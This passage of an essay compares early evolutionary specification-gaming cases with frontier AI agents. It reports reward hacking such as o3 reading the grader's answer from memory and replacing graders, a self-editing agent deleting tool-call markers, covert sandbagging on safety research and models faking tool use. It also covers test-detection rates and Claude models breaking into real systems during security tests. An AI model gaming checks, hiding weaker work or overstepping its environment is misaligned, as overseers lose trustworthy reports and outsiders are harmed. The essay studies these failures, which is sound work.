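Under this rule, replication rates should not have improved. Lehman and colleagues report that the rates stayed constant at first and then started to rise. Ofria eventually realized that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop replicating, so they seemed harmless in the test but copied themselves quickly elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

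Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept improving because the organisms began to perform the tasks at random. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the task in the normal environment.

A simple model shows why this worked. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability *q*, and the system eliminates it if it does so during the test. It survives with probability 1 − *q* and then gets a fraction *q* of the full speed advantage, so its average gain is proportional to

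*q*(1 − *q*)

This is largest when *q* is ½. If Ofria had tested each mutant *k* times and eliminated it after a single fast result, the gain would have been proportional to *q*(1 − *q*)ᵏ, which is largest when *q* = 1/(*k* + 1). With ten tests, the best strategy is to perform the task about 9% of the time, and an organism that does so still passes all ten tests 39% of the time. Repeating the test would therefore have made the behavior rarer without eliminating it.

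Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each organism's lineage. The system eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Current models can also detect tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. As with Ofria's organisms, a model that does well in a test may not behave well elsewhere.

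Ofria's digital organisms had no concept of a test. His procedure repeatedly eliminated their fast-replicating relatives, and the survivors had a fixed response to certain inputs. A frontier model can suspect a test that it has never encountered, because it was trained on human writing, which is full of descriptions of tests. It can also put that suspicion into words, which gives researchers a clue that Ofria did not have.

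Suspicion also does not have a fixed effect on a model's behavior. In Ofria's story, the organisms that recognized the test always stopped replicating, because those that kept replicating did not survive. But Phan and colleagues found that agents did not cheat less in episodes where they voiced suspicion that someone was testing their honesty. Suspicion might have no effect, or it might make some agents more careful and others less. Ofria's story is therefore not a reason to assume that a model that recognizes a test is hiding something.

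A rate of 96% also makes the effect hard to measure. Out of 100 cases, only four would show how the model behaves when it doesn't raise the possibility of a test. Even if it behaved well in all four, its true rate of misbehavior in those cases could be as high as 53%. Ofria's experience suggests making tests resemble normal use, and also monitoring normal use directly, because realistic tests may not be enough. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI do something like this kind of realistic testing when they replay real conversations with a new model.

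### Deleted files and altered graders

The GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct answers also has an obvious modern counterpart. The scoring program gave full marks when it could not find those files, even to programs that were clearly still broken.

Language models do similar things. According to *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), researchers have documented that models with access to a program's tests may delete the failing ones or write code that handles only the tested cases, instead of fixing the program. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes more elaborate examples. In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already computed the correct answer, so o3 wrote code that searched the software's memory for that answer and returned it. The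 code also stopped the timer from waiting for the chip to finish, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the grader with a version that always reported success.

GenProg and o3 both produced programs that got high scores by interfering with the measurement. GenProg's program did so by accident. When it deleted the files, the faulty scoring program gave every candidate a perfect score, so it gained no advantage over the others. By contrast, o3 wrote comments in its code explaining how the trick would work.

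GenProg also had no information beyond the score about what the researchers wanted. METR likewise points out that the boat in CoastRunners, which circled for points instead of finishing the race, could not have known it was cheating. But when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics chip task followed the user's intention, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. In some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions did match the user's intention.

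Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference in one task that METR examined closely. o3 also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists do research with real-world consequences, though METR acknowledges that o3 may have realized the scenario was fictional. A later model, Claude Opus 5, is an even clearer case. Phan and colleagues asked it to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven of its designs were rejected, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, and opened the file in its next action.

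The models may also have learned to cheat in a different environment from the one where they were tested. GenProg found its exploits by searching in the same environment where it used them, so changing that environment could solve the problem. METR's tests gave o3 no reward, and METR interprets the cheating as a habit from training that carried over to similar tasks. If so, fixing METR's scoring software would improve the measurements but leave the habit in place. It would be better to fix the training environment, and METR suggests correcting flaws in the scoring there instead of simply penalizing the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. Penalties could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

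### How often frontier models cheat

METR found that o3 hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On another set, called RE-Bench, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate above 30%, and on one RE-Bench task it eventually did so in every run. One possible reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different.

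Even these figures may be too low. METR compared two ways of finding cheating in a set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking unusually high scores found three cases and an AI monitor found four, including two that both methods found. If the methods were independent, the usual estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. But this estimate would miss any kind of cheating that neither method can detect.

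In September 2026, Phan and colleagues published a broader comparison of nine agents. In most of their tasks, the wording makes clear that the user expects honest work, but the researchers plant a clue to a shortcut. For example, in one task for a competition, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent counts as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the clue. The overall figure averages ten categories, one of which measures how far the agent shifts its answers toward the user's opinions.

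| Agent | Overall | Repairing software | Professional documents | Chess and Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% | 100% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% | 100% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% | 100% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 55% | 100% |

These rates come from tasks that the researchers designed to tempt the agents, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. Phan and colleagues note that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planned, so it does not prove that the agent is honest.

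Cheating rates vary so much between tasks that they are hard to predict from toy environments. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated about 50% of the time on average across nine categories of task, excluding the one about users' opinions. Using that average to predict the rate in each of the nine would give an average error of about 34 percentage points. A simulation with different agents and goals is unlikely to predict a model's behavior in a particular kind of task better than the model's own overall record does.

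Small changes to the setup also affected how often models cheated. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time on average in its developer's own agent software, where it normally runs, and 97% of the time in a general-purpose alternative. In a chess task, changing one sentence to ask the agent to show its ability against other players, instead of beating the best chess programs, sharply reduced cheating. Earlier models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they found.

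Of the nine categories, software repair had the lowest average rate of cheating across the agents, about 22%, and mathematical research had the highest, about 83%. GenProg might have led a forecaster to expect the most cheating in software repair. Developers have had the most practice at noticing such tricks there, which may be part of the reason for the low rate, but the study does not test this.

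### Agents that rewrite their own code

Open-ended systems built on language models resemble the toy cases more closely, because they also keep variants of a program according to a score. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple coding agent and kept an archive of its descendants. In each iteration, the system chose a parent from the archive, favoring agents with good scores and few offspring. The parent studied its test results, proposed an improvement and changed its code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran properly and could still edit code. The language model inside the agents did not change. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of a selection of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original.

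In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to use the same method to correct a fault. When the language model was working with very long text, it sometimes reported using tools that it had not used. For instance, it wrote that it had run a set of tests and that all of them had passed, when it had run none. The researchers made the software add special markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that the tool call was fake. An agent could earn up to 2 points per task, one for not faking tool calls and one for using tools in every call to the model.

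One agent averaged 1.67 points over three tasks without cheating. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes. It had removed the markers from the record instead of solving the problem, so the scoring program could no longer detect imitations. Its instructions said not to change the markers. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the code.

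This is a much closer match to GenProg's deleted files than o3's tricks are. In both cases, the system rewarded a change that destroyed the evidence the score depended on. It is unclear whether the agent meant to cheat. A comment in its code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, which is a normal change for a programmer to make. The search would have kept the change whatever the reason. Someone who knew about the GenProg case could have predicted that an agent able to edit its own records might disable a check that relied on them.

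In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents also rewrite the procedure they used to improve themselves. In one of the more welcome surprises, agents built, without being told to, a memory that later generations could consult and tools to track which changes had helped. One agent that was learning to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers at one point predicted acceptance 99% of the time and was right only 49% of the time. The system detected and corrected the imbalance, and accuracy rose to 63%.

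In a robotics task in *Hyperagents*, agents wrote reward functions for training a four-legged robot. After practicing on walking, they had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. A robot can do fairly well at this by standing tall, much as Krcah's towers scored well without jumping, but the agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump. This shows that a search does not always end at the easiest solution, although this robot could not have grown into a tower because its body was fixed.

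Zhang and colleagues discuss the danger that such agents could exploit weaknesses in their evaluations. Their experiments kept the scoring procedure outside the agents' control, and the main experiments also kept the rule for choosing parents outside it. In a smaller experiment, they let agents change that rule, and all five runs quickly arrived at versions of a well-known formula for balancing promising options against untried ones. The runs converged on a method as well as a result, probably because the language model had been trained on text about the formula.

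### When the judges evolve too

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) added coevolution by letting the evaluators improve along with the agents. In one experiment, some agents wrote scientific papers and others reviewed them. For a period, one fixed reviewer scored all the writers while challenger reviewers competed on a set of real papers with known acceptance decisions. At the end of the period, the best challenger could replace the fixed reviewer, and the system discarded all scores that depended on the old reviewer.

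The comparison system evolved a reviewer but kept a fixed one to judge its writers. The evolved reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers accepted by a reviewer that had since been replaced, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of papers by the coevolved writers and 32% of human papers, and agreed with the real decisions 80% of the time.

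Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and this reviewer may simply have learned to distrust the style of AI writing. The writers' progress is also hard to judge. On average, four automated reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers by the comparison system's writer and 40.5% of those by the best coevolved writer. But one reviewer accepted only 5% of the best coevolved writer's papers while another accepted 86%, and no human reviewers read them.

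The toy experiments on coevolution give good reason to worry that writers and reviewers could improve by each other's standards without producing better papers. Requiring the reviewer to keep doing well on known decisions about real papers limits this risk. The toy experiments gave no reason to expect a reviewer to favor AI-written papers, but this was predictable from earlier research, which had found that language models tend to prefer their own writing.

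### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents did real harm outside their intended environments. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Bogdan, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. They found no attempt at concealment.

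Phan and colleagues describe another incident, in which OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure during an evaluation and then breached a separate company. They cite OpenAI, which identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

Toy agents had left their intended environments before. Hiders ran out of the hide-and-seek arena, and agents in StarCraft II moved out of the area that the training program controlled. Anyone who knew of these cases would have had reason to check what lay beyond the boundary of a security test. But the hiders could harm nobody by leaving the arena, whereas a single wrong network setting gave the Claude models access to other people's computers.

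The cause was also different. Toy agents left because doing so earned more reward, and they had no beliefs about whether their world was real. The Claude models had a false description of their situation and gave too little weight to the evidence against it. In a sense, they did the opposite of Ofria's organisms, which distinguished the test from the normal environment. A model that often suspects it is being tested may therefore be risky even if it never tries to deceive its testers, because it might be careless with real systems that it mistakes for simulated ones.

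Cutting the test machines off from the internet would have prevented the break-ins, whatever the models believed. Similarly, read-only permission would have protected the OpenClaw user's email.

### Covertly weaker work on safety research

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a surprise with no clear precedent in toy environments. OpenAI staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it helped with some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description, and did not say that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

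The weaker work was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The fault was that the model appeared to cooperate, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

Toy cases usually suggest that scores will be too high, because a search keeps whatever raises them. GPT-6 Astra instead scored lower than it could have. Ofria's organisms also underperformed, but only in the test, where doing so let them survive. Nobody has identified a comparable benefit for GPT-6 Astra. Its shortfall grew during reinforcement learning, so training may have rewarded something that led to it, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

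A toy agent could not have had the same reason to behave like this. The walkers in POET have no information about why they are made to cross a course, so they cannot object to the purpose. The reasoning of a model trained on human writing can include doubts about a task, and its training text includes accounts of people who quietly do poor work on assignments they disapprove of. Human employees would have been a better guide to this failure than evolving programs. AI safety researchers had also discussed deliberate underperformance, which they call sandbagging, well before OpenAI's report.

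### What the toy cases foretold

The toy cases were a good guide to the general kind of failure in several of these examples. A reader of Lehman and colleagues' collection in 2018 could have predicted that capable AI systems would sometimes interfere with their tests, behave differently when tested, and use parts of their environment that the designers had overlooked, all of which have happened. Such predictions also had grounds outside the toy cases, since Phan and colleagues trace the warning about badly chosen objectives to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

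The matches between toy cases and failures in frontier models are also weaker evidence because we chose them afterward. With dozens of toy cases available, someone can find a rough parallel for almost any new failure. A stronger test would be to forecast a new model's behavior from the toy cases alone and record the forecasts before anyone examines the model.

The toy cases are probably most useful for deciding what to check. The stories about GenProg are a good reason to keep answer files where an agent cannot reach them, though they don't show how often an agent will look for them. The toy cases are much less useful for choosing a remedy, because similar behavior can have different causes. Changing the scoring program was enough for GenProg, which carried no learned behavior into its next task. A developer who did only that for o3 might find the model cheating on a different test. A developer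 who had learned from the toy cases to distrust unusually high scores would also have had little reason to investigate GPT-6 Astra's low scores.
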